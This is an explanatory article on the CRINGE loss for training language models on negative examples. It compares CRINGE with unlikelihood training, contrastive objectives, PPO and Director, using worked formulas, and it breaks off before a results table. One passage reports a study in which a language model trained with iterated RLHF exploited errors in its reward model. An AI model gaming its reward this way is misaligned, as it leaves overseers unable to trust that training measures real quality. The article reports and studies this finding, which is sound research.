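# The CRINGE loss: training language models on negative examples, preference pairs and their own labelled outputs

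## Why train on examples of what not to say

The CRINGE loss is a method for fine-tuning a language model on responses that it should not give. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues at Meta AI, November 2022) introduced the method, whose name abbreviates "ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration". Ordinary training teaches the model to imitate every text in its data. The CRINGE loss does the same with good responses and adds a penalty for bad ones, which lowers the score of each token in a bad response relative to the score of another token that the model already ranks highly.

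### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text.

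Training runs the same computation on text where the next token is already known. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Take the prompt "The capital of Australia is", and pretend that the vocabulary has only three tokens.

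| Next token | Logit | Probability | Logit after one step | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3.00 | 67% | 2.33 | 36% |
| Canberra (correct) | 2.00 | 24% | 2.76 | 55% |
| Melbourne | 1.00 | 9% | 0.91 | 9% |

The cross-entropy before the step is −ln(0.245), about 1.41. Its gradient with respect to each logit is the token's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct token. A step of size 1 against that gradient therefore adds 0.76 to Canberra's logit and subtracts 0.67 from Sydney's and 0.09 from Melbourne's. Real training changes the logits only indirectly, by changing the model's weights. All prompts share those weights, so an update on one sentence also shifts the probabilities of many others.

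### What good examples leave out

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model with cross-entropy on prompts paired with good responses. It is the standard way to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions.

Sydney did lose probability in the example, so cross-entropy does discourage wrong tokens. But the size of the push depends only on how probable each token was, so a slur and a harmless synonym with the same probability are pushed down equally. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) likewise argues that cross-entropy may not suppress repeated words enough, because it treats the tokens that most need suppressing the same way as the far larger number of irrelevant ones.

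Fine-tuning on a good response also directly trains the model's predictions only along that response. A bad response that starts differently soon reaches text that no good example contains, and the loss doesn't include the model's predictions there. Those predictions change only as a side effect of updates to the shared weights.

Training only on good responses can also make bad ones more probable. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) took a dataset of dialogues in which people had marked one of two responses as better, and fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, on only the better responses. The log-probabilities of the better and worse responses rose together, and the worse response sometimes ended up more probable than the better one. They explain that training moved the model towards dialogue in general, which both responses resemble, and that nothing in the loss penalised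 the worse response. This pilot study used one small model and one dataset, so it shows that the effect can happen but gives little evidence of how large it usually is.

More good data does not obviously help. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, measured how often a conventionally trained model repeated itself when it always chose the most probable next token. In its continuations, 43% of word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They attribute this more to the training objective than to the amount of data, since models trained on much larger corpora had the same fault. Cross-entropy fits the whole distribution and gives little special weight to getting the most probable token right, even though that is the only token this decoding method uses. It also scores each prediction as a continuation of human-written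 text, whereas in use the model has to continue its own text, including any errors.

Sometimes the training text contains the unwanted behaviour. Adolphs and colleagues give the example of online conversation, where people often answer toxic remarks with toxic replies. A model that imitates these conversations well will do the same. Filtering the data removes such examples, but it doesn't teach the model what to avoid when a user types a toxic remark.

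*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which updates a model token by token towards a given text, with later methods, which use judgements of whole responses and can include negative feedback. The CRINGE loss does not fit neatly into either category, because it takes a judgement on a whole response and applies it token by token.

### Binary feedback and preference pairs

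People can judge a response on its own or against another response to the same prompt. A good or bad label on a single response is binary feedback, and a prompt with a response labelled bad is a negative example. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled.

Much binary feedback comes from the thumbs up and thumbs down buttons in chat products. For *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), Xu, Ju and colleagues collected it from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users who clicked thumbs down could also give a reason, for example that the message was off topic or nonsensical. Researchers have also paid crowdworkers to build collections of particular failures, including toxic replies and replies that contradict earlier parts of the conversation.

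Preference pairs are harder to collect, because someone has to produce two responses and show them side by side. Companies hire professional labellers for this, and Lambert says a smaller contract costs about $500,000. Chat applications sometimes show a user two answers and record the choice. In a few domains, software can build the pairs by matching a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one, or a poem that obeys an instruction with one that ignores it. Another method pairs the highest-rated response to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

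A preference pair shows only which of two responses is better, so both may be wrong or both acceptable. One good and one bad response to the same prompt can always make a preference pair, but a pair does not provide reliable binary labels for its two responses. The original CRINGE loss cannot be applied to pairs unchanged because penalizing every rejected response would sometimes penalize acceptable ones. Adolphs and colleagues did not include ranked responses in their study.

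Training on comparisons between answers is more common. The advantage of binary feedback is that users give it during ordinary use, one message at a time, and no one has to generate a second answer.

### Reward models and PPO

Human labels run out quickly, so developers often train a second model to imitate them. Such a reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns either a score or a good/bad label. With binary feedback it is simply a classifier. With preference pairs the usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which *Lecture 8* on the website of Lambert's book describes as the backbone of reward modelling:

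probability that A beats B = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the responses people preferred get high probabilities. Only differences between scores matter, so a score by itself doesn't show whether a response is acceptable. Each score also combines helpfulness, honesty and everything else the labellers cared about into one number.

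A developer can use a reward model without retraining the language model. A reranker, for instance, has the language model write several candidate responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This is simple and often effective, but every reply requires generating and scoring several candidates, and the language model is still as likely to write bad ones.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead uses the scores to change the language model. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. In each cycle, the language model responds to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and PPO adjusts the weights to make responses that scored better than expected more probable and those that scored worse less probable. PPO limits how much the model gains from moving far in a single update, and practitioners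 usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. PPO therefore learns from bad responses, but it needs fresh text throughout training, a reward model, and usually another network to estimate the expected score. Hong and colleagues list its instability and the long search for workable settings among its drawbacks. Wolfe recounts in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that PPO was the default in most early reinforcement learning on language models. Recent work on reasoning relies on GRPO, which doesn't need the network that estimates the expected score.

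### A bad response with no correction

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, gets the reply "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and clicks thumbs down. The developer learns that the reply is bad, but the click doesn't identify "Sydney" as the faulty token or supply the correct answer, "Canberra". A person could easily add both here, but a developer with a hundred thousand clicks cannot correct each reply by hand. Many bad replies also have no single faulty word, since a reply can be off topic from beginning to end.

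Two earlier losses each handle part of this. Unlikelihood training, from Welleck and colleagues, lowers the probability of an unwanted token without needing a replacement for it. But the probability that "Sydney" loses must go to other tokens, and the loss does not steer it towards sensible ones. Jiang and colleagues object that it can end up raising the probability of irrelevant tokens. Their contrastive token objective compares the unwanted token directly with the correct one, which gives the update a definite direction. It works for repetition because the training text contains the correct next word at every position, but a thumbs down comes with no such text.

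Adolphs and colleagues use the model's own predictions in place of the missing correct tokens. At each position in the bad response, they take the model's top k tokens, leave out the one that actually appears there, and sample a substitute from the rest. Nobody checks whether the substitute is correct, so in the Australian example it could be "Canberra" or "Melbourne". The method assumes the model is good enough to rank reasonable candidates near the top, which they list as a limitation.

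The CRINGE loss does not identify which token is at fault. It penalizes every token of the bad response, including "The" and "capital" as well as "Sydney". Training on good responses in the same run raises the probability of many of the same ordinary words, which presumably limits the damage.

### From unlikelihood training to Pairwise CRINGE

The main papers on this line of work appeared between 2019 and 2024 and used models that are several generations old as of late 2026. Their results are best read as a record of how the losses compared on those models. Most of the papers come from one circle of researchers. Jason Weston of Meta is an author of the papers on unlikelihood training, the CRINGE loss and BlenderBot 3x, and submitted the one on Pairwise CRINGE. When the CRINGE loss beats unlikelihood training, a research group is improving on its own earlier method.

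The idea of training on negative examples is older than large language models. Welleck and colleagues place their method, unlikelihood training, in a family that includes the structured perceptron of 2002. Methods in this family raise the scores of true examples and lower those of negative ones, which are often a model's own mistakes. They posted their paper in August 2019 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They wanted to reduce repetition, so they could use words that had already appeared in the text as negative tokens and needed no human labels. In July 2020, *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* used the same loss to make dialogue more consistent. It trained on collected examples of what a model should not do, which is close to the problem the CRINGE loss later addressed.

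Jiang and colleagues published the contrastive token objective in May 2022, with experiments on the smallest version of GPT-2. Six months later, Adolphs and colleagues introduced the CRINGE loss. They tried it on chatbots of 400 million and 2.7 billion parameters, aiming to avoid toxic replies, avoid contradictions and improve open-ended conversation. They also had the trained model write new responses, labelled these with a classifier and trained again on the enlarged data. This repetition is why the name includes the word "iterative". They presented the work at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Toronto in July 2023.

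By then, researchers had already applied the loss to feedback from the public as well as to research datasets. In June 2023, Xu and colleagues described BlenderBot 3x, an update of Meta's chatbot that combined the CRINGE loss with a reward model. The update drew on a public deployment that had gathered more than 155,000 pieces of user feedback.

*Some things are more CRINGE than others* (27 December 2023, revised 22 April 2024) extended the CRINGE loss to preference pairs, in a method called Pairwise CRINGE. Its experiments used GPT-2 Medium and Llama-7B. By then, PPO and direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, were both standard methods, and Pairwise CRINGE had to compete with them.

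## Computing the loss on a bad response

Binary CRINGE, the original 2022 loss, handles a bad response one token at a time. For each token it uses only the model's logits at that position, so it needs no second model or newly generated text.

### One negative token, step by step

In this example, a user has marked the reply "The capital of Australia is Sydney" thumbs down. We add "Perth", with a logit of 0, and "cheese", with a logit of −2, to the earlier toy vocabulary of Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. Adolphs and colleagues' method computes the loss on the last token, "Sydney", as follows.

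1. Run the model on the prompt and the reply so far ("The capital of Australia is") to get a logit for every token. Sydney has 3, Canberra 2, Melbourne 1, Perth 0 and cheese −2.
2. Set the negative token aside and keep the k highest-scoring tokens among the rest. With k = 2, these are Canberra and Melbourne.
3. Sample one of them as the alternative token, using a softmax over those k logits alone. Canberra comes up 73% of the time and Melbourne 27%.
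4. Compare the negative token's logit, s_neg, with the alternative's, s_alt:

CRINGE loss = log(1 + exp(s_neg − s_alt))

If the draw is Canberra, the loss is log(1 + exp(3 − 2)), or 1.31. If it is Melbourne, the loss is log(1 + exp(3 − 1)), or 2.13.

The formula is ordinary cross-entropy on a vocabulary of two tokens, Sydney and the alternative. Softmax over their logits gives the alternative a probability, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 when the two logits are equal and approaches zero as the alternative's logit rises above Sydney's. When Sydney's logit is much higher, each increase of 1 in the gap adds about 1 to the loss.

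The same calculation runs on "The", "capital" and every other token of the reply, with a new alternative each time. At each position, the context contains the earlier tokens of the bad reply, not the alternatives to them.

### The full objective

Good responses in the training data get the usual cross-entropy, and the two parts add up to

total loss = cross-entropy on good responses + alpha × CRINGE loss on bad responses

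When alpha is zero, the method is supervised fine-tuning. Adolphs and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 when training against toxic and contradictory replies, and used 0.5 for open-ended conversation. They suggest adjusting alpha when removing one fault makes the model worse at something else.

The cross-entropy part teaches good answers and also helps keep the text fluent. In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) trained models with other token-level penalties and found that, without cross-entropy on the acceptable tokens, the output turned into gibberish after a few steps. They didn't test the CRINGE loss, but it has the same weakness in principle, because lowering one logit and raising another does nothing to keep the text as a whole fluent.

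### The published code

Adolphs and colleagues provide PyTorch code that handles good and bad responses in the same batch. Each token has a label, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The code computes both losses for every token, then multiplies the cross-entropy by the label and the CRINGE term by one minus the label, so good tokens keep only the cross-entropy and bad tokens keep only the CRINGE term. A mask also zeroes the loss on padding, the filler that makes short responses as long as the longest one in the batch.

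Step 2 is awkward to run on many positions at once, because the negative token is among the model's top predictions at some of them and not at others. The code therefore fetches the top k + 1 tokens at every position and masks one, leaving k candidates. It masks the negative token if that is among the k + 1, and otherwise the token with the lowest logit. Masking subtracts ten billion from the token's logit, so the sampling step can never pick it. In the example with k = 2, the code fetches Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne and masks Sydney. If the bad reply had ended in "cheese", the code would have fetched the same three cities and masked Melbourne.

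The listing's default is k = 1, but the experiments used k = 5. Anyone who copies the code without setting k will do no sampling, because the alternative is then always the model's highest-scoring token other than the negative one. The training tables list only k = 5, so the published results don't show whether another value would work better.

The listing applies its masks to per-token losses, so the caller has to turn off PyTorch's default averaging. The pseudocode puts the alternative first in the two-way comparison and the listing puts it second, which gives the same loss. But the listing also passes its padding setting to that comparison, where the correct class always has index 1. If the tokenizer's padding token also has index 1, PyTorch would treat every CRINGE term as padding and return zero for it.

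### Which logits move

Adolphs and colleagues don't print the gradients, but they follow from the formula in two lines. Write d for s_neg − s_alt. The derivative of log(1 + exp(d)) is exp(d) / (1 + exp(d)), which is σ(d), the same function that appears in the Bradley–Terry model. Raising the negative token's logit by one raises d by one, and raising the alternative's logit lowers it by one. A training step of size 1 on the logits therefore

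- lowers the negative token's logit by σ(s_neg − s_alt),
- raises the alternative's logit by the same amount, and
- leaves every other logit where it was.

The second effect occurs because the code lets the gradient flow through the sampled logit. If the code treated that logit as a constant, the loss would lower the negative token's logit without raising any other.

The size of the step also has a simple form in probabilities. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so

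σ(s_neg − s_alt) = p_neg / (p_neg + p_alt)

where p_neg and p_alt are the two tokens' probabilities under the full softmax. Only the balance between the two tokens matters. The push is 0.5 whenever they are equally likely, whether each has a probability of 40% or 0.001%.

### Unlikelihood on the same token

The unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues, for a single negative token, is

unlikelihood loss = −log(1 − p_neg)

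In the example, Sydney has a probability of 64.1%, so the loss is −log(0.359), or 1.02. Welleck and colleagues derive the gradient in an appendix as part of their combined objective. A gradient step of size 1 lowers the negative token's logit by p_neg and raises the logit of each other token i by p_neg × p_i / (1 − p_neg). These increases are proportional to the tokens' current probabilities and add up to p_neg.

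The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 on the five tokens. Each cell gives the change in the logit and, in brackets, the token's new probability.

| Token | Logit | Probability | CRINGE, Canberra sampled | CRINGE, Melbourne sampled | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (negative) | 3 | 64.1% | −0.731 (33%) | −0.881 (36%) | −0.641 (40%) |
| Canberra | 2 | 23.6% | +0.731 (53%) | 0 (32%) | +0.421 (43%) |
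| Melbourne | 1 | 8.7% | 0 (9%) | +0.881 (28%) | +0.155 (12%) |
| Perth | 0 | 3.2% | 0 (3%) | 0 (4%) | +0.057 (4%) |
| cheese | −2 | 0.4% | 0 (0.5%) | 0 (0.6%) | +0.008 (0.5%) |
| Loss before the step | | | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.02 |

The two losses are on different scales, so the difference between 1.31 and 1.02 means little. The steps are comparable, and here they are similar in size, but they differ much more when the model is unsure. Suppose 50 tokens each have a probability of 2%, and one of them is the negative token. Its logit equals any alternative's, so CRINGE lowers the negative token's logit by 0.5 and raises the alternative's by 0.5. Unlikelihood lowers the negative token's logit by 0.02 and raises each of the other 49 by about 0.0004. After one step, the negative token's probability is 1.2% under CRINGE and 1.96% under unlikelihood.

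Unlikelihood has little effect on a token once its probability is small, even if no other token is more likely, whereas CRINGE keeps lowering the token's score until it ranks well below the alternatives, as Adolphs and colleagues intended. It is less clear that a large update is desirable when the distribution is flat, because a flat distribution often means that many continuations are fine, in which case the penalised token probably was too.

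The formulas also imply a closer relation between the losses, which none of these papers mentions. If we sample an alternative from the whole vocabulary except the negative token, in proportion to probability, then lower the negative token's logit by p_neg and raise the alternative's by the same amount, the expected update is exactly the unlikelihood update. CRINGE instead samples only from the top k tokens and moves the two logits by p_neg / (p_neg + p_alt), which is never less than p_neg.

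### Does unlikelihood promote the wrong tokens?

Jiang and colleagues divide the vocabulary at each position into the correct token, the negative tokens and the irrelevant tokens, which are all the rest. They argue that unlikelihood training may fail to lower a negative token's probability and that it raises the probability of irrelevant tokens.

The first complaint holds only when several tokens are negative at the same position. It came from work on repetition, where unlikelihood training counts every earlier token as negative. Suppose two negative tokens have probabilities of 60% and 10%. Penalising the first raises the second's logit by 0.15, while the second's own penalty lowers it by only 0.10, for a net rise of 0.05. A bad response supplies only one negative token per position, and unlikelihood always lowers that token's logit.

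The second complaint holds for logits, because every entry below Sydney in the last column of the table is positive. But tokens the model ranks higher get larger increases, and "cheese" gets 0.008. Tokens outside the top two get a tenth of the total increase of 0.641. In a real vocabulary, the share outside the top k could be much larger when the distribution is flat, though thousands of tokens would split it.

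A token's probability can fall even when its logit rises. Suppose the model gives one token 90%, the negative token 5% and a third token 5%. One unlikelihood step raises the third token's logit by 0.003, but its probability falls from 5.0% to 4.8% because the first token's logit rises by 0.047. When Jiang and colleagues list irrelevant tokens as "unchanged" under their own objective, this describes only the logits. The probabilities still shift whenever the other logits move. Under CRINGE, the probabilities of all the tokens left out of the comparison change by the same factor, so they keep the same proportions to one another.

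In the original use of unlikelihood, the training text contains the correct next token at the same position, so cross-entropy also acts there and pushes irrelevant tokens down. Welleck and colleagues' formula shows that, with one negative token and alpha at 1, irrelevant logits rise overall only if the negative token has more than half the probability. A thumbs-down response has no correct token at that position, so there is no cross-entropy term to offset the rise. Jiang and colleagues' objection therefore applies more fully to learning from bad responses than to the repetition problem for which they raised it.

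There is some experimental support for this. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a model with 220 million parameters, to summarise news articles and, separately, to reply to online comments. Automatic tools flagged invented facts and toxic words in the model's output, and further training penalised the flagged tokens. Once unlikelihood had removed at least three quarters of the unwanted content, "??" appeared 324 times in the summaries, up from none, and 1,122 times in the comment replies, up from 4. The counts fell to 67 and 1 when they changed only the penalty on flagged tokens, replacing it with one that sets an exact target in which the flagged token has no probability and the others keep their proportions. They conclude that unlikelihood goes wrong because it doesn't specify where the removed probability should go. According to the logit formula, the penalty directly raises a token like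 "??" by almost nothing, so the damage presumably builds up over many updates to the shared weights.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) see the same redistribution as an advantage. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems by penalising its wrong answers and ignoring its right ones. Their penalty is the token's probability, which moves the logits in the same direction as unlikelihood but with steps multiplied by 1 − p_neg. The share of test problems that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.6% that PPO reached using both right and wrong answers. With 256 attempts per problem, the model still solved 96.9%, the same as before training, while a model trained only on right answers fell to 91.2%. They attribute the results to each update moving probability to tokens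 that were already plausible under the model. This explanation depends on the model already being good at the task, and they recommend the approach for models with strong prior knowledge.

More recent papers on reinforcement learning raise the opposite concern, that probability becomes too concentrated on the most likely token. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that a negative update raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, so the top-ranked alternative gains most. *SPS* (2026) calls the result a squeezing effect, in which penalising an already very unlikely token hardly changes its probability and instead concentrates probability on the most likely token. The effect is strong when the update follows the logarithm of the token's probability, as it usually does in reinforcement learning, because the push on the penalised token is then 1 − p_neg, which is largest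 for rare tokens. If the bad reply had ended in "cheese", one such step would raise Sydney's logit by 0.64, compared with 0.003 for an unlikelihood step.

CRINGE can still cause squeezing, to a degree that depends on k. With k = 1, the upward push always goes to the most likely alternative. A larger k spreads the push across more candidates, and the formula slightly favours the less likely ones, since a sampled token's logit rises more when its probability is lower. But a larger k also allows an occasional poor sample. With k = 4 in the example, "cheese" is sampled 1.2% of the time, and its logit then rises by 0.993.

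### Doing without the correct token

The contrastive token objective that Jiang and colleagues proposed in place of unlikelihood is nearly the same formula as CRINGE:

contrastive token loss = log(1 + sum of exp(s_neg − s_correct) over the negative tokens)

Here s_correct is the logit of the token that comes next in the training text. The negative tokens are the M tokens before it, excluding any that match the correct token, and a token that occurs twice counts twice. With a single negative token, this loss equals the CRINGE loss with the correct token replacing the alternative token.

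They tested the contrastive loss by fine-tuning the smallest GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with M = 60. When the model always chose its most probable next token, 50.9% of the four-token sequences in its continuations were repeats after ordinary training, 33.9% after token-level unlikelihood and 0.8% after contrastive training, compared with 1.1% in human text. The gap between the two methods is large, but the choice of loss may not explain all of it, because unlikelihood penalised all earlier tokens and the contrastive loss only the nearest 60. Contrastive training also made the model much worse at predicting short passages of human text. On passages of 50 tokens, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 26 to 64, compared with 27 after token-level unlikelihood.

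A thumbs-down response provides nothing to use as s_correct, and even a corrected reply would help only a little. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" aligns with the bad reply token by token, but most corrections differ in length and wording. After the first difference, the two texts no longer share a context, so a word from the good reply is not the right continuation of the bad one.

Adolphs and colleagues say that filling the slot with a sampled alternative uses the model as an "approximate oracle". In their tests, the resulting loss performed better than unlikelihood training in most cases. Pairwise CRINGE later used the same term, multiplied by a gate.

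### When the alternative is wrong too

The assumption that the model ranks acceptable tokens near the top holds only partly in the example. More than a quarter of the time, CRINGE draws Melbourne and promotes a wrong answer, with a bigger step than it uses for Canberra (0.881 against 0.731). Over many draws, Canberra's average increase per step is still larger, at 0.534 against Melbourne's 0.237, because Canberra is drawn more often. But if the model had ranked Melbourne above Canberra, the averages would be reversed, and the loss has no way of detecting this.

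For toxicity, the assumption fails when all of the model's leading candidates are insults, and the loss then trains the model to replace one insult with another. Further rounds of training can correct this if a person or a classifier labels the new output. Adolphs and colleagues saw improvements with both model sizes they tried, but did not study how the results depend on the quality of the model supplying the alternatives. A stronger model should generally supply better ones.

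The model also learns little from bad responses it would hardly ever write. If the thumbs-down reply had ended in "cheese" and the draw had been Sydney, the push would have been 0.007. Such a small push limits the harm from promoting Sydney, but for the same reason, negative examples written by people or other models may have little effect where the model already prefers something else.

### Harmless tokens in a bad response

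CRINGE can penalise the harmless words in a bad response more than the mistake. After "The capital", a model might give "of" a probability of 90% and the next most likely token 5%. The table shows how far one step of size 1 lowers the penalised token's logit in four cases. The probabilities for "of" are invented, and the table's figures are calculated from the formulas.

| Penalised token (probability) | Alternative (probability) | CRINGE | Unlikelihood | Penalty used by Zhu and colleagues |
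|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" (90%) | nearest rival (5%) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Sydney (64%) | Canberra (24%) | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| one of 50 equal tokens (2%) | another of them (2%) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| cheese (0.4%) | Sydney (64%) | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

CRINGE and unlikelihood both push harder on "of" than on "Sydney". The penalty that Zhu and colleagues used does the opposite, because its factor of 1 − p_neg shrinks the step on tokens the model gives high probability. They list this as an advantage, since such tokens are often ordinary grammar that happens to appear in a wrong answer. But the factor also shrinks the step on mistakes that the model gives high probability.

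A simplified case shows how much of this damage good responses can repair. Suppose that in some context "of" appears g times in good responses and b times in bad ones, and that only one other token is plausible there. Cross-entropy pushes the probability of "of" up and CRINGE pushes it down, and the two cancel when it reaches g / (g + alpha × b). With equal counts and alpha at 1, the model then chooses "of" half the time. Lowering alpha to 0.5 raises that to two thirds. With alpha at 1 and nine good examples for every bad one, it is nine tenths. Real training stops well before this balance, and the sample replies that Adolphs and colleagues print are mostly ordinary English. The calculation is still some reason to keep alpha modest when bad examples are plentiful, and to include good responses to the same kinds of prompt.

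Studies of reinforcement learning have found that penalising harmless tokens can also hurt correct answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses how an update on one token affects another through the shared weights. Penalising a token in a wrong answer can make a token in a right answer less likely when the two have similar gradients. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) scores each token in a wrong mathematics answer by how much penalising it harms the right answers. Many of the highest-scoring tokens were correct steps in the reasoning, including "odd", "prime" and "intersection". Neither paper deals with CRINGE, but the mechanism requires only shared weights and a penalty on every token.

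The direct remedy is to label tokens instead of whole responses. Zhang and colleagues point out that a text is usually unacceptable because of some part of it, and that annotators generally have to find an offensive phrase or invented fact before they can mark a reply as containing one. They cite a study of long answers to questions in which annotators took about as long to mark the faulty passages as to judge the whole answer. The CRINGE code could use such labels unchanged, because it already reads one label per token. A developer could mark "Sydney" as bad and the five words before it as good, and the code would apply the penalty to "Sydney" alone.

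## Repeating the training on the model's own outputs

Under the CRINGE loss, a model learns little from a bad response it would hardly ever have written. It learns more from bad responses it generated itself, which Adolphs and colleagues use as a second source of data.

### The training loop

The loop needs prompts with responses labelled good or bad, and a person or classifier to label the model's outputs.

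1. Train the language model on all the labelled data, good and bad.
2. Have the trained model respond to the prompts in the original data.
3. Have the labeller mark each new response good or bad.
4. Add the new responses to the data, keep the old ones, and return to step 1.

Two rounds mean two training runs, with one batch of new responses between them. Adolphs and colleagues describe training each model "to completion", with a limit of 20,000 steps for the 400-million-parameter chatbot and 8,000 for the 2.7-billion-parameter one. Their pseudocode doesn't reset the weights between rounds, so the second run appears to start from the first run's final weights.

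A second round can repair a mistake that the first one introduced. Suppose the first round lowered the logit for "Sydney" but often drew "Melbourne" as the alternative token, so the logits are now 3 for Melbourne, 2 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. The model answers "Melbourne", and the labeller marks the reply bad. With k = 2, the next alternative is Canberra 88% of the time, and that draw moves the two logits by 0.73 in the right direction. The old "Sydney" example stays in the data and now has little effect, but it would have more if Sydney's logit rose again. The repair depends on the labeller correctly marking "Melbourne" as wrong.

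The loop also adds good examples. If the classifier approves 94.5% of the new responses, as it did on toxic test prompts after one round, a thousand responses add 945 good examples and 55 bad ones. The second round would then mostly train the model to imitate its own approved outputs, and the CRINGE loss would apply to only a small part of the new data. Adolphs and colleagues didn't test adding the good and bad examples separately, so it is unclear how much of the second round's improvement comes from the CRINGE loss.

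### Labels, rounds and alpha

Adolphs and colleagues propose labelling the outputs in each round with a classifier trained on the original good and bad examples, though people could label them instead. Like a reward model in reinforcement learning, the classifier judges the model's outputs, but it does so between training runs and gives only a good/bad label. Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) also used binary labels from a classifier in *Click*. They argue that training towards a classifier's exact scores could carry over more of its biases.

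Labelling errors matter more as the model improves. Zheng and colleagues' toxicity classifier labelled 82% of test messages correctly. If it were that accurate on both toxic and harmless responses, and a model wrote 1,000 responses of which 50 were toxic, it would flag 41 toxic responses and 171 harmless ones, so four fifths of the new negative examples would be mistakes. A more accurate classifier would make fewer mistakes, but their share of the negative examples would still grow as toxic responses became rarer. The harmless responses that a classifier flags probably resemble toxic ones in topic or wording, and penalising them could make the model avoid those topics.

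Adolphs and colleagues assume that people don't mislabel outputs on purpose, but they warn that a public chatbot will meet "trolls" who do. Even honest users pass their biases on to the model through their labels.

The 2022 experiments stopped at two rounds. Meta later ran three rounds on a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, and *Some things are more CRINGE than others* repeated the training with preference pairs. The nearest evidence on longer runs comes from reinforcement learning. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter model with PPO for four rounds, using a larger model in place of human labellers. For most of their methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. After four, the language model still exploited errors in the reward model to a small extent.

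Wolf and colleagues' set-up had one advantage over the CRINGE loop. They collected new labels on the current model's outputs each round and retrained the reward model on them, whereas the CRINGE classifier is trained once, on the original data. As the language model changes, its responses become less like the ones in that data. Wolf and colleagues also found that restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was robust, and that a model that had overoptimised early often failed to recover if training continued from its own weights. They got much better results by keeping the data from all earlier rounds. The CRINGE loop also keeps its earlier data, but uses it to train the language model and not the classifier.

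Adolphs and colleagues tried four values of alpha, from 0.5 to 5, on the smaller model, but they don't report which worked best or whether the best value differed between rounds. It might well differ, since the second round changes the ratio of good to bad examples. They name both alpha and the number of rounds as ways to control the trade-off between removing a fault and keeping general quality.

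### Director and the other baselines

The strongest competitor was Director, which Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, had published a few months earlier. Three of them, including Jason Weston, are also authors of the CRINGE paper. Director is a language model with a second output layer. The usual layer gives each possible next token a probability, and the additional one estimates, for each of the same tokens, the probability that it is acceptable. Good and bad examples both train the second layer. To generate text, the program combines the two:

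probability of a token ∝ language-model probability × (probability that it is acceptable)^γ

Suppose the language model gives Sydney 67%, Canberra 24% and Melbourne 9%, and Director's second layer rates them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5. With γ = 1, Canberra's probability rises to 66%. With γ = 5, the value Arora and colleagues used against toxicity, it rises to 98%. Director can therefore suppress a token even when the language-model layer gives it a high probability. CRINGE has to change the model's ordinary predictions, but the result is a standard model that runs on existing software. Speed is not much of a reason to choose between them, since Director took 0.32 seconds per example in Arora and colleagues' toxicity test and the plain model took 0.23.

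Adolphs and colleagues also tested a version of Director in which both layers share their weights, apart from two extra parameters. The other baselines were

- unlikelihood training, with its own search over alpha;
- a reranker that uses a 300-million-parameter classifier;
- FUDGE, which uses a classifier of the same size to rescore the top ten tokens at every step;
- PACER, a faster relative of FUDGE that also reranks the finished candidates; and
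- a "sigmoid" model, which replaces the softmax with a separate yes/no probability for each token, so that training can push bad tokens towards zero directly.

The CRINGE paper copied the results for the reranker, FUDGE and PACER from Arora and colleagues and used newly trained models for the rest. Retraining didn't weaken Director, which scored 95.2% on toxicity, compared with 90.3% in its original paper, or 93.3% with an extra regularisation term.

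None of the three tests includes a control model trained only on the good responses in the labelled data. The tests can therefore compare ways of using negative examples, but they can't measure how much the negative examples add.

### Avoiding toxic replies

The toxicity test began with BlenderBot 1, a 400-million-parameter chatbot trained on Reddit conversations. Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned it on labelled comments from Wikipedia discussions and on two collections of safe and unsafe dialogue. They then gave it toxic Wikipedia comments that it had not seen and measured how many of its replies a classifier rated safe. To check whether it could still hold a normal conversation, they had it continue small talk from the ConvAI2 dataset and computed F1 against the human replies.

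The table gives these results along with those of the contradiction test described below. All figures are percentages.

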